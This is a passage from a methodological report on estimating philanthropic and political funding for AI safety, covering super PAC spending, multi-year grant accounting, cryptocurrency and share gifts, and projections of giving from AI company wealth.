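Trackers can speed up the second and third steps. Transformer's tracker updates every six hours but covers only selected committees (Transformer's *About This Tracker*), so it can miss new ones.

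For the largest committees, it is worth reading the whole filing, because the contributions line can leave out some of the money received. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows $3.91 million in contributions for the first half of the year, but $4.91 million in total receipts. The other $1 million came from Public First Action and is listed separately under other receipts.

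### Advocacy groups with published grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's results make some advocacy money visible:

| Group | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,621,000 | $772,000 |
| Encode | $50,000 | $516,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | $288,000 | None listed |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | None listed | None listed |
| **Sum** | **$1,959,000** | **$1,288,000** |

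The first column falls in the 2024 election cycle and the second in the 2026 cycle, but neither covers a full cycle because the fund also held rounds in 2023 and 2026. Both columns show grants to the groups, not what the groups spent on elections or lobbying. Estimating that spending requires their lobbying reports and tax returns. The same types of records are the best starting point for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group that appears in neither round.

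The Action Fund is a separate legal entity from the Center for AI Safety, a charity that received $1,146,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round. A program that matches recipients by name might merge the two or delete one as a duplicate. Encode presents the opposite problem because it is one group listed under two names. The 2024 grant is for Encode Justice, through the March On Foundation, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant went directly to Encode AI Corporation.

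The column for the receiving charity can also show what a grant is allowed to pay for. The AI Policy Institute's 2025 grant went through The Hack Foundation, a charity, so none of it could legally support a candidate.

The fund's yearly totals already include all of these grants, so giving the Action Fund its own row would double-count $1.62 million for 2024.

### Public First in the 2026 election cycle

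Public First Action launched in late 2025, so it spent nothing in the 2024 cycle. Its network includes three super PACs: Public First, Jobs and Democracy PAC (which backs Democrats), and Defending Our Values PAC (which backs Republicans).

The figures for independent expenditures are the most reliable. By 1 December 2026, Jobs and Democracy had spent $18.49 million (Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026)) and Defending Our Values had spent $7.88 million (Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026)), for a total of $26.37 million. The third committee spent nothing on candidates itself and gave most of its money to the other two (Transformer's *Public First* (2026)).

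By comparison, Leading the Future, a rival network that wants lighter regulation, spent $27.38 million on the primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and at least $54 million in all, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined primary spending at $50.7 million. Subtracting Leading the Future's $27.38 million leaves about $23.3 million for Public First. Citation Needed's *Public First* gives the same figure for Public First's total spending. If both are right, only about $3 million of the $26.37 million came after the primaries.

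Citation Needed's figure for money raised is less useful. It shows the network raising $12.9 million, far less than it spent, probably because expenditure reports arrive within days and donor reports take months. The page also groups $3,154,900 under "Anthropic PBC", but that is the sum of six employees' personal gifts.

Public First says it has spent more than $63 million on the midterms, according to NDTV Profit. That is at least $36 million more than the independent expenditures its super PACs reported to the FEC. Part of the difference is money for other committees, including $3 million that UA.News reports went to one supporting Scott Wiener, a California candidate for Congress. The rest could include staff, state races, and advertising that discusses AI policy without telling people how to vote. An estimator should use $26.37 million as the verified figure for election spending and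 give the $63 million in a note.

Like Public First, the Guardrails Alliance wants stronger safeguards. It spent more than $1 million opposing two candidates and $300,000 supporting another. An estimator would have to check whether the group's aims fit the scope rule before counting that money.

### Anthropic's gift

Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million. Most early news reports said $20 million, which was correct until Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million on 21 July. Anthropic said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. Transformer's tracker also lists two gifts totalling $40 million, but this probably isn't independent confirmation, because Public First Action doesn't have to report its donors to the FEC. The group's Form 990 for 2026 will show total contributions, but the group won't have to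 name Anthropic publicly.

The amounts the super PACs received are consistent with the restriction. Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). The second Anthropic gift brings the total to at least $100 million, so at least $60 million came from other donors, or about $55 million if the group's figure includes outside gifts to its super PACs. The group had given the super PACs $24.34 million by the end of September, so it didn't need Anthropic's money to fund them.

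The gift may still have helped with elections indirectly. Anthropic's money can pay for staff and public education, which leaves more of the other donors' money for campaigns. And if election spending legally has to stay below half of the total, $40 million spent on education allows Public First Action to spend almost $40 million more on elections.

The line between education and campaigning isn't always clear either. Transformer describes an advertisement that praised a New Jersey congressman and told voters to ask him to stand firm on AI safeguards. The advertisement didn't tell them how to vote, so it wouldn't necessarily count as political activity for tax purposes.

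Only part of the $40 million is likely to be for catastrophic risk. The policy aims in Anthropic's announcement of the first gift also included job growth, child protection and keeping AI technology away from America's adversaries. An estimator can't divide the money among these aims without Public First Action's accounts.

### How one donation can appear several times

Suppose a donor gives $5 million to a 501(c)(4) organisation, which passes $3 million to a super PAC, which spends it on advertising. The $5 million appears in both the donor's records and the organisation's fundraising total, and the super PAC reports $3 million received and $3 million spent. Adding all four figures gives $16 million. If the estimate already has a row for the donor, it should leave out the other three figures.

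The Public First network has an extra stage, because one super PAC gives money to the other two. The table shows what each had raised by 30 September 2026:

| Super PAC | Total raised | From Public First Action | From Public First | From others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | $4.91 million | $1.00 million | n/a | $3.91 million |
| Jobs and Democracy | $20.74 million | $15.40 million | $4.05 million | $1.29 million |
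| Defending Our Values | $8.41 million | $7.94 million | $0.30 million | $0.17 million |
| **Sum** | **$34.06 million** | **$24.34 million** | **$4.35 million** | **$5.37 million** |

Only the $5.37 million in the last column was new to the network. Adding it to the $100 million or more that Public First Action raised gives about $105 million, or about $100 million if the group's figure already includes it. Adding Anthropic's $40 million, Public First Action's $100 million, the super PACs' $34.06 million and their $26.37 million of advertising would give just over $200 million, but would count some of the money more than once.

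The usual netting rule is hard to apply when a 501(c)(4) organisation doesn't name its donors. A donor advised by Longview or Coefficient Giving could have given to Public First Action, and outsiders couldn't match the two records. Leaving political money out of the main total keeps any such gift from being counted twice there.

### Whether political spending is philanthropy

An estimate could count political spending as philanthropy because donors may see it as another way to reach the same goal, even though the tax deduction differs. Someone who wants AI companies to face mandatory safety tests could fund a think tank to design the tests, a 501(c)(4) organisation to lobby for them or a super PAC to help elect candidates who support them. Leaving out donations to the 501(c)(4) and the super PAC would make AI policy look more neglected than it is.

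The main argument against counting election spending as philanthropy is that it buys influence over who holds office, and charity law excludes it for that reason. A candidate also votes on taxes, health care and war, so a gift to a campaign supports much more than AI policy. Some donors also have a commercial interest in the result. Citation Needed reports that critics have suggested Anthropic promotes policies that would benefit its own business.

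There are also practical reasons to exclude campaign money from the total. Opposing sides' campaign money cancels out in a way that research grants don't, since each side may spend more simply because the other has. An increase from $20 million to $40 million could leave both sides where they started, so it is a poor measure of how much the field can achieve. Totals for other causes usually exclude campaign money too, so including it only for AI would distort comparisons between causes.

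Lobbying and public education fit the definition of catastrophic AI risk work, so published grants for them belong in the main total. Election spending should have a separate line. Money that a 501(c)(4) organisation raises from unnamed donors should also have its own line, because nobody can check it for double counting or divide it between advocacy and elections.

| Money | Treatment |
|---|---|
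| Grants to charities that do some lobbying | Main total |
| Published philanthropic grants to 501(c)(4) organisations, if within scope | Main total, marked as advocacy |
| Other money raised by 501(c)(4) organisations | Political line |
| Company gifts to 501(c)(4) organisations | Political line, marked as company money and left out of the industry-linked line |
| Super PACs' money from outside their network | Political line |
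| Individuals' gifts to candidates | A note, because the donors' reasons are unknown |
| Company PACs such as AnthroPAC | Leave out |

The line for political spending should show each calendar year and the total for the two-year cycle, because spending peaks in election years. For 2025, the only visible transfer from Public First Action to its super PACs is $50,000 on 24 December, and Public First started 2026 with no cash. Public First Action may have raised much more before the new year, since one of its leaders said in early 2026 that the group had raised nearly $50 million. Its Form 990 for 2025 should show how much of that the group received in 2025.

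## Assigning multi-year commitments to years

In 2026, Coefficient Giving granted $68 million over three years to Epoch AI and just over $70 million over two years to Redwood Research. These grants add about $138 million to that year's commitments, but they pay for about $58 million of work in a full year, with $22.7 million at Epoch and $35 million at Redwood.

The table shows the same two grants on all three bases, assuming that both start on 1 October 2026, that Coefficient Giving pays for each year in advance, and that the recipients spend at a steady rate.

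| Year | Commitment | Disbursement | Expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $138 million | $57.7 million | $14.4 million |
| 2027 | $0 | $57.7 million | $57.7 million |
| 2028 | $0 | $22.7 million | $48.9 million |
| 2029 | $0 | $0 | $17.0 million |

The total for 2026 is almost ten times higher by commitment than by expenditure. The middle column depends entirely on the payment schedule, and would match the first if Coefficient Giving paid both grants in full at the start.

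Commitments are the best guide to what funders intend, so they suit grant applicants who want to know whether funders are expanding. Disbursements show cash flow, which matters to a treasurer checking that money will arrive before payroll is due. Expenditure shows how much work people are doing now, so it is the right basis for a donor judging how neglected the problem is. It is also the hardest to observe, and estimators usually have to derive it from commitments.

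### Spreading a grant evenly

The simplest conversion divides the grant by its length in years. Most grants don't start on 1 January, so the first and last years need a part-year adjustment:

Expenditure in a year = *A* × *m* ÷ *M*

Here *A* is the amount of the grant, *M* is its length in months, and *m* is the number of those months that fall in the year.

An earlier grant to Redwood shows why the adjustment matters. Open Philanthropy recommended $10.7 million over 18 months, or about $594,000 a month. If the period started on 1 January, $7.13 million would count toward the first year and $3.57 million toward the second. If it started on 1 October, $1.78 million would count toward the first calendar year, $7.13 million toward the second and $1.78 million toward the third.

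Long grants also affect totals for years after the award. In 2021, Open Philanthropy awarded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI $11 million over five years, or $2.2 million a year. If work started on 1 July 2021, the formula assigns $1.1 million to 2021, $2.2 million to each year from 2022 to 2025, and $1.1 million to 2026. A list of grants awarded in 2025 would miss the $2.2 million for that year. An estimate of a year's expenditure therefore needs records going back at least to the oldest grant still running that year.

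A renewal can also overlap with the grant before it. Redwood received $36.6 million in November 2025, less than a year before the new grant. If that money was also meant to last two years, Redwood would have about $53 million a year while both grants were running, instead of $35 million. Such a sum is worth comparing with the recipient's past budget before it is used.

### Recipients that grow or hire slowly

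Spreading a grant evenly assumes that the recipient spends as much in the first month as in the last. This is unlikely for Epoch, which is roughly tripling its capacity, according to Coefficient Giving. The new grant is more than double the funder's total support over the previous four years, which averaged less than $8.5 million a year. Spending $22.7 million a year from the start would require Epoch to do most of its hiring at once.

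Suppose instead that Epoch's spending from the grant grows by 50% a year. It would spend $14.3 million in the first year, $21.5 million in the second and $32.2 million in the third. Spreading the grant evenly would then overstate spending by 58% in the first year and understate it by 30% in the third.

These errors cancel out across a field if funders commit the same amount every year, because some grants are starting while others are ending, but not if commitments are growing. If commitments doubled every year and every three-year grant followed Epoch's hypothetical path, spreading each grant evenly over its three years would overstate the current year's expenditure by about 20%. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments more than doubled in 2025 and will probably almost triple in 2026, so this is a problem for recent totals.

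Universities often start grant-funded work late, so *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* assumed a fixed schedule for the grants that the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015. The grants supported academic work due to end in 2018, so the table compares that schedule with spreading the money evenly over three years from two possible starting dates.

| Method | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | Later |
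|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Centre for Effective Altruism's schedule | 0% | 37% | 31% | 32% |
| Even spreading from 1 July 2015 | 17% | 33% | 33% | 17% |
| Even spreading from 1 January 2016 | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The last row is within four percentage points of the Centre's schedule in every year, so choosing the right start date matters more here than choosing how to distribute the spending after it. The Centre assumed a slight delay in spending because university administrations usually take several months to release money. A similar delay would be a sensible default for university grants today, although the Centre warned that its schedule, based on aggregate data, would be wrong for individual grants. Some researchers start work before the money arrives.

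The Centre also expected that slow hiring at new research centres, including the one at Berkeley, could hold down the field's spending in 2017. If slow hiring also held down spending from Berkeley's 2021 grant, Berkeley would have spent some of the money in later years, or returned it if the funder didn't agree to an extension.

### Resolution's missing term

The $160 million grant to Resolution is larger than the Epoch and Redwood grants combined, but neither Coefficient Giving nor Resolution has said how many years it covers. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs.

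A count of commitments should include the full $160 million, with a note that $52 million is conditional. For expenditure, the best option is to show what different terms would imply:

| Assumed term | Base only, per year | Full grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | $54 million | $80 million |
| Three years | $36 million | $53.3 million |
| Five years | $21.6 million | $32 million |

With Resolution included, the three grants total $298 million of commitments in 2026. They would fund between $79 million and $138 million of work in a full year. The spread in that range is due entirely to uncertainty about Resolution, so asking the organisation for its planned budget would improve the estimate more than refining the figures for the other two grants.

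Spreading the commitment evenly across years is probably least accurate for Resolution's first year. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), the nonprofit was founded in June 2026 and announced the commitment in the week of 10 July. A new organisation can't employ a full team immediately. Resolution could spend quickly on computing, one of its two main planned costs, but it says it won't do large training runs. The base amount also includes a small budget for regranting, which an estimator should subtract if they count the recipients of those grants separately.

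The July announcement also makes it very unlikely that the $352 million Coefficient Giving committed in August includes Resolution's grant.

### Converting a whole portfolio

An estimator who knows a funder's total commitments for each year, but not the length of each grant, can still roughly estimate annual spending. The next table uses Coefficient Giving's commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and assumes exactly $1 billion for 2026. It also assumes that every grant starts on 1 July and lasts the same number of years.

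| Length of every grant | Work in 2026 from 2024 grants | From 2025 grants | From 2026 grants | Total for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $0 | $176 million | $500 million | $676 million |
| Two years | $42 million | $176 million | $250 million | $468 million |
| Three years | $56 million | $117 million | $167 million | $340 million |

A billion dollars of commitments could thus fund $340–680 million of work in the same year. (The three-year total leaves out the last few months of grants from 2023, for which Coefficient Giving has published no comparable total.) The figure for 2026 may well be lower, because much of the money came after July and many recipients are still hiring.

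The gap between commitments and payments also appears in Coefficient Giving's funding across all causes. Good Ventures supplied roughly $800 million of what the organisation directed in 2025, while Forbes India puts Tuna and Moskovitz's donations in fiscal 2025 at more than $600 million. Grants approved but not yet paid could explain much of the difference. The fiscal year may also cover different months, and both numbers are rounded, so they don't give a reliable ratio for converting commitments into payments.

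### Promises that fail

Some commitments are never paid, and some payments are returned. The FTX Future Fund is the main example in this field. Estimates of its AI safety grants in 2022 include about $20 million for February to June and about $32 million for the period up to the start of August.

That would mean $12 million of grants in about a month, compared with an average of $4 million a month before. July may have been busy, but the two figures might also be based on different definitions of AI safety. For a count of awards up to August, the $32 million is the better choice because it comes from the fund's grants database.

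FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and recipients had to return many of the donations they had received after 11 August, so the $32 million only covers grants up to that date. Recipients may not have kept all of the earlier money, since US law lets a bankruptcy estate challenge some transfers made up to two years before the filing. Neither figure separates grants that the fund paid from those it had only promised. The $32 million is therefore a maximum for what AI safety projects received from the listed grants. Finding out how much they kept would require matching each award with the recipient's accounts and any settlement with the estate.

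Suppose the fund had promised a project $1 million and paid $600,000 before it collapsed. The project spent $250,000 on research and later agreed to return $400,000. The three bases would treat this as follows:

- The original commitment is $1 million. A corrected series should reduce it to the $200,000 that the project kept, and say so.
- Disbursement is $600,000 in 2022 and minus $400,000 in the year of the repayment.
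- Expenditure is still $250,000, because the researchers did the work. The missing $50,000 had to come from somebody else.

If another donor gave the project $50,000 to complete the repayment, an expenditure estimate shouldn't count that gift as new research, because it pays for work the estimate already includes.

### Does Coefficient Giving's $2 billion add up?

The $2 billion reported for all of Coefficient Giving's causes in 2026 is less than the total for three of them. GiveWell's charities ($1 billion), AI and biosecurity add up to at least $2.15 billion. The gap could come from timing, the choice of accounting basis or an inaccurate $2 billion figure.

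TNW attributed the $2 billion figure to Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, but it is the interviewer's description in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Berger gave no total for the year. He said that Coefficient Giving had so far spent more than twice as much as last year. TNW also added the statement that about half of the $2 billion is for GiveWell's charities.

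Timing could account for part of the gap. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the $1 billion includes $175 million promised seven months earlier. According to GiveWell, the board approved the $175 million on 8 December 2025. Counting it in 2025 would reduce the 2026 sum to $1.975 billion, but that would leave only $25 million for every other cause, including farm animals and scientific research. In 2025 everything except AI and biosecurity received roughly $580 million, including whatever went to GiveWell's charities. The other causes aren't shrinking either, since Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) announces growth across that whole portfolio.

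The choice of basis makes a much bigger difference. By 30 November Coefficient Giving had funded only about $373 million of grants on GiveWell's recommendation in 2026, according to Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*. The same announcement promises another $3.5 billion for the following two years, so the total for 2026 depends heavily on how an estimator treats money for GiveWell's charities:

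| How the GiveWell money counts | GiveWell | AI and biosecurity | Sum before other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything promised during 2026 | $4.325 billion | $1.15 billion | $5.475 billion |
| The allocation for 2026 | $1 billion | $1.15 billion | $2.15 billion |
| Grants funded by 30 November | $0.373 billion | $1.15 billion | $1.523 billion |

The last row leaves almost $480 million for other causes within a total of $2 billion, which is plausible. More GiveWell grants may follow in December, but probably not enough to use the whole allocation. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) forecasts that its grantmaking, including other donors' money, will approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026.

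Counting payments would lower the AI part as well. If Coefficient Giving paid the Epoch, Redwood and Resolution grants one year at a time, and Resolution's full grant lasted three years, the first payments would total $111 million instead of $298 million. That alone would reduce the $2.15 billion to about $1.96 billion.

So a difference in basis can explain the gap, but the evidence slightly favours a simpler explanation, which is that $2 billion was a loose or outdated figure. If Berger was comparing spending so far in 2026 with all of 2025, Coefficient Giving had already passed $2 billion by late August. It could hardly have done so without counting the GiveWell allocation in full. (If he was comparing the same months of both years, his remark is consistent with a lower total.)

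Expectations were also rising quickly. In June, BusinessDay's *The money is changing. Africa's institutions should be ready for it* reported that Coefficient Giving expected to grow by half in 2026, which implies about $1.5 billion. The following month, Coefficient Giving added $825 million for GiveWell's charities. If nothing else in the forecast changed, the total would be about $2.3 billion.

The $2 billion is a poor basis for estimating AI spending. Subtracting $1 billion for GiveWell's charities and $150 million for biosecurity would leave at most $850 million for AI, and much less after allowing for other causes. Coefficient Giving's own forecast of over $1 billion is a better figure for AI commitments in 2026, but it shouldn't be treated as the amount spent on one year's work.

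## Valuing gifts of cryptocurrency and company shares

A gift of cryptocurrency or shares is harder to assign to a year than a cash grant, because its value can change many times before anyone spends it. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens that are often valued at $665.8 million. He had expected the institute to get $10–25 million for them.

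### Four values for one gift

Suppose a donor promises a million tokens to a grantmaking charity in November 2024 and hands them over in February 2025. The charity sells them that spring, which pushes the price down, and makes its first grants by December.

| Value | Price per token | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Market price on the day of the pledge | $20 | $20 million |
| Market price on the day of transfer | $15 | $15 million |
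| Proceeds after sale | $11 on average | $11 million |
| Amount granted out in 2025 | n/a | $3 million |

The $3 million belongs in an estimate of spending for 2025, because the other $8 million hasn't reached anyone working on AI risk. The remainder counts toward later years' totals as the charity grants it. If the recipient does the work itself, the amount to count is what it spent during the year. The proceeds are still worth recording because, apart from investment returns, they limit how much the charity can grant later.

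Accountants normally use the value on the day of transfer, and there is a case for estimators doing the same. Anyone can look up the price, and the method treats tokens like cash. Jaan Tallinn gave 350 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 50 bitcoins to Faculty, a London AI company, and Fortune (2020) reports that the company's filings valued them at about $434,000 and $316,000 on the dates of the gifts. That works for small amounts of a heavily traded currency that the recipient sells immediately. It works badly for a large holding of a token with few buyers. (Tallinn's gifts to Faculty paid for work on present-day problems such as biased algorithms, so a narrow total would exclude them anyway.)

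### Buterin's Shiba Inu tokens

The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke currency, gave Buterin a large part of the token supply so that they could use his name in their marketing. *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest* (Malwa, 2026) reports that he sold what he could, donated $50 million to GiveWell, and split the rest equally between the institute and CryptoRelief, which paid for medical infrastructure in India.

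The price fell as soon as people heard about the Indian gift. Fortune (2021) reports that the gift amounted to 10% of the available coins and that the price dropped 33%, which left the whole currency worth $7.6 billion. On those figures, the donated coins were worth about $1.1 billion before the news and $760 million after it. Buterin says CryptoRelief got roughly as much for its half as the institute did, which would be about $500 million, less than half of the $1.1 billion they were worth before the news.

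There are four figures for the institute's half:

| Figure | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Buterin's expectation | $10–25 million | What he thought the institute could get by selling |
| Buterin's later account | About $500 million | Proceeds |
| The institute's 2021 revenue | $549.5 million | All income that year, including other gifts |
| The usual headline | $665.8 million | Probably a market price around the time of the gift |

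The last two figures come from InfluenceWatch's profile *Future of Life Institute*. The revenue figure makes Buterin's rough figure of $500 million believable. The headline figure is about a third higher than the proceeds, and Buterin's guess was too low by a factor of at least 20.

### What the institute has spent

The institute's accounts are easy to misread, because they seem to show it giving away most of the money within two years:

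| Year | Income | Grants to charitable organisations | All other expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $549.5 million | $16.1 million, including other expenses | |
| 2022 | $4.4 million | $372.7 million | About $6.3 million |
| 2023 | $5.1 million | $9.9 million | About $6.5 million |
| 2024 | $21.3 million | $17.4 million, including other expenses | |

The middle two rows come from the Future of Life Institute's accounts for 2022 and 2023, and the last from ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which summarises the institute's tax returns.

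The $372.7 million was probably mostly a transfer to a related charity. The Future of Life Institute says that Buterin's gift "in part serves as an endowment", and reports on its finances page that endowment funds covered the gap between its income and spending in 2025. But its *Audited Financial Statements* show total assets of only $6.35 million at the end of 2024, including $31,395 of digital assets, so the endowment must be held elsewhere. Part of the 2022 money may also have gone to a sister organisation, the Future of Life Foundation, which reported $25.0 million of contributions that year, according to Cause IQ.

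The institute's income for 2023 supports this explanation. Its audited accounts show $4,874,714 of donor contributions, but InfluenceWatch quotes the institute as reporting income of $624,714. The difference is $4,250,000, a round sum that looks like a withdrawal from the endowment. According to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute*, only about $85,000 of the $21.1 million in contributions for 2024 came from new donors. Adding up the institute's yearly income would therefore count parts of Buterin's gift twice.

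Another $150 million or so came off the institute's balance sheet in 2022 but isn't among the expenses in the table. This was most likely a fall in the value of the institute's investments, which isn't spending either, since cryptocurrency prices fell sharply that year.

The institute spent about $56 million from 2021 to 2024, or $14 million a year, excluding the $372.7 million. This estimate is too low if the 2022 transfer included grants to outside projects, or if related organisations also spent some of the money on their own work. Malwa's statement that the institute is "deploying hundreds of millions of dollars" could be true of the whole group, but the institute's own expenses don't support it.

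In 2023 about 60% of the institute's expenses were grants, a third were its own programmes, and the rest was management. Buterin says it has moved from the broad plan he supported, which covered all the major risks, towards cultural and political campaigning. He calls its biosafety strategy of building refusals into AI models and DNA synthesis machines "very fragile", and worries that it could lead to a ban on open-source AI. He also praises some of its recent work, including a declaration that drew support from both left and right. An estimator should classify the campaigning as advocacy. The institute also works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology, so a total limited to AI should include only a share of its spending.

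McAleese allowed $30 million a year for this gift, but he assumed too little money ($300 million) and too fast a rate of spending (over ten years). Using the institute's actual expenses of $17.4 million would reduce his philanthropic total for 2024 from $154 million to about $141 million, before excluding any work on other risks.

The eight grants on the Future of Life Institute's public list for 2025, worth $7.08 million, are only part of what it spent that year. The 2021 gift also funds most of the institute's own programmes, and no other funder's row for 2025 includes that gift. The institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 are the best source for the full amount.

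### Two gifts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI received about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency from an anonymous donor in 2021 and about $4 million from Buterin. These gifts are simpler to count because MIRI does its own research. A count of disbursements should include what MIRI got from selling the coins, which is probably close to the $19.6 million total if it sold them promptly. A count of expenditure should spread the money over the years MIRI spent it.

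An organisation spending $5 million a year, for example, could fund itself for almost four years with $19.6 million. It might hardly appear in funders' grant lists during that time, so an estimator could wrongly conclude that it had shrunk. It is also worth asking MIRI whether either donor restricted when it could spend the money.

### Tallinn's ether pledge

Tallinn used the price of ether to decide how many dollars to give. Tallinn (2020), in *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*, made a commitment for the five years from 2020 to 2024, with this formula:

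Minimum giving in a year = 20,000 × the lowest price of ether that year

Using the lowest price protected him if the currency crashed, but it also meant that nobody could know the minimum he had pledged until the year was over. In May 2021, when Fortune's figures imply a price of about $3,600, someone might have valued the pledge at $72 million. The minimum for that year turned out to be $14.4 million.

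| Year | Lowest price of ether | Minimum | Grants he reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Not given | About $2 million | $4.3 million |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9 million | $23 million |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8 million | $44 million |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42.0 million | $51 million |
| **Sum** | | **About $102 million** | **About $144 million** |

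The minimum for 2020 is approximate because Tallinn says only that he gave about twice as much as he had to (*Jaan Tallinn’s 2020 Philanthropy Overview*, 2021).

The last column is the one to use because it shows dollars granted, which need no further valuation. It covers all the causes he supports, and much of the money is also counted in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's totals.

The yearly figures aren't perfectly comparable. Tallinn reports "endpoint grants", which should exclude money for regranting, but *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2022) notes that the 2021 figure includes $1.9 million for organisations that regrant. The same post mentions a substantial project that he left out and might report a year or more later, so a later total could include earlier spending. The totals for 2022 and 2023 include administrative costs (Tallinn, 2023, *Jaan Tallinn's 2022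 Philanthropy Overview*; Tallinn, 2024, *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview*), but the $51 million for 2024 doesn't. Without those costs, his grants were $22.9 million in 2022 and $43.2 million in 2023, so they grew by 18% in 2024 instead of 16%.

The formula no longer applies to 2025. By April of that year, Tallinn had promised at least $10 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, and the fund later recommended more than three times that amount.

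### Pledges of shares in AI companies

Shares in a private company have no daily market price, and their owners usually need the company's permission to sell. Estimates of the shares' value rely on the company's latest valuation, which can change greatly between funding rounds.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the time, investors valued the company at $350 billion, up from $4.1 billion in the spring of 2023. If the founders together own 13% of Anthropic, the pledge was worth about $36 billion. By May the valuation had risen to $900 billion and the value of the pledge to about $94 billion. The $58 billion increase came from the higher valuation rather than additional giving, and neither amount is spending on AI risk.

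Many Anthropic employees have also pledged shares to charity, and the company says it will match them. Some of these shares are in donor-advised funds. An estimate should count the grants from those funds, not the value of the shares they hold. If the company's matching shares go into the same funds, the grants already include any spending from the match.

People can sometimes donate a company's shares before it lists on a stock exchange. *My 2025 donations (so far)* (2025), for example, mentions a round in which people could donate OpenAI equity. Grants from such a round count in the year the fund makes them.

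Likewise, a spending total should count the OpenAI Foundation's grants but not the value of its stake in OpenAI, which rose from about $130 billion in October 2025 to about $220 billion by May 2026.

### Ransohoff's projection of $37 billion a year

The best-known forecast of giving from AI wealth adds these three holdings together. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, describes it as "napkin math":

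| Source | Calculation | Assets | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of $850 billion | About $220 billion | $22 billion |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of 13% of $900 billion | About $90 billion | $9 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | An earlier estimate, raised for the new valuation | About $60 billion | $6 billion |
| **Sum** | | **About $370 billion** | **$37 billion** |

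The $37 billion covers all causes and is Ransohoff's estimate of what the donors would like to spend. She says actual spending could be much lower. If valuations doubled and donors aimed to spend 15% a year, her estimate would be roughly $100 billion.

TNW traces Alexander Berger's forecast of $40 billion a year to Ransohoff's model, so it isn't an independent estimate. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) is more sceptical and compares the excitement with earlier waves of interest in the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott's donations.

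The asset figures are reasonable given the valuations. For the employees, Ransohoff started from an estimate of $20–40 billion at the $350 billion valuation. Scaling that to $900 billion gives $51–103 billion, so her $60 billion is near the bottom of the range.

The 10% payout is also reasonable for ordinary philanthropic assets. Ransohoff gives average payouts of 5–9% for foundations and 20–25% for donor-advised funds. Applying the foundation range to the OpenAI Foundation and the founders, and the donor-advised fund range to the employees, gives a total of $28–43 billion. But those averages come mostly from institutions that can sell their assets, and these donors mostly can't sell theirs yet.

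The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest reason to doubt the projection in the near term. It accounts for $22 billion of the projected $37 billion, but it has promised at least $1 billion for its first year of expanded giving, which is under 0.5% of its stake. According to the news digest Mentat, it isn't legally a private foundation, so it has no required payout. Replacing the $22 billion with $1 billion reduces Ransohoff's total to $16 billion.

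Neither company had listed by August 2026. In *AI’s new millionaires want to disrupt philanthropy*, Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz (2026) expected both to follow SpaceX, which had listed that summer, and Berger's forecast also depended on the listings going ahead. Existing shareholders usually have to wait about six months after a listing before they can sell, so even if one of the companies had listed on 1 October 2026, a 180-day lock-up would have lasted until the end of March 2027. Private share sales and early releases from a lock-up could make some money available sooner, but a listing in late 2026 would probably add little to that year's grants.

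Nobody knows what share of the money will go to AI safety. The placeholder for the OpenAI Foundation's narrow AI risk spending, $48.8 million, is about 5% of its first $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's $351 million for AI in 2025 was about 35% of its total. The next table applies both shares to several versions of the projection:

| Assumptions | All causes | 5% for AI safety | 35% for AI safety |
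|---|---|---|---|
| Ransohoff's | $37 billion | $1.9 billion | $13 billion |
| Half the valuations, or half the payout | $18.5 billion | $0.9 billion | $6.5 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation gives $1 billion; the rest as projected | $16 billion | $0.8 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Half the valuations and half the payout | $9.3 billion | $0.5 billion | $3.2 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation gives $1 billion; Anthropic's valuation and donors' payout both halve | $4.8 billion | $0.2 billion | $1.7 billion |

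The highest AI figure, $13 billion, is more than 50 times the lowest, about $240 million. The highest is especially hard to believe because the OpenAI Foundation would have to raise its giving to $22 billion a year and spend over a third of its money on AI safety. Even the lowest would add more than 40% to the sum of Manifund's figures for 2025.

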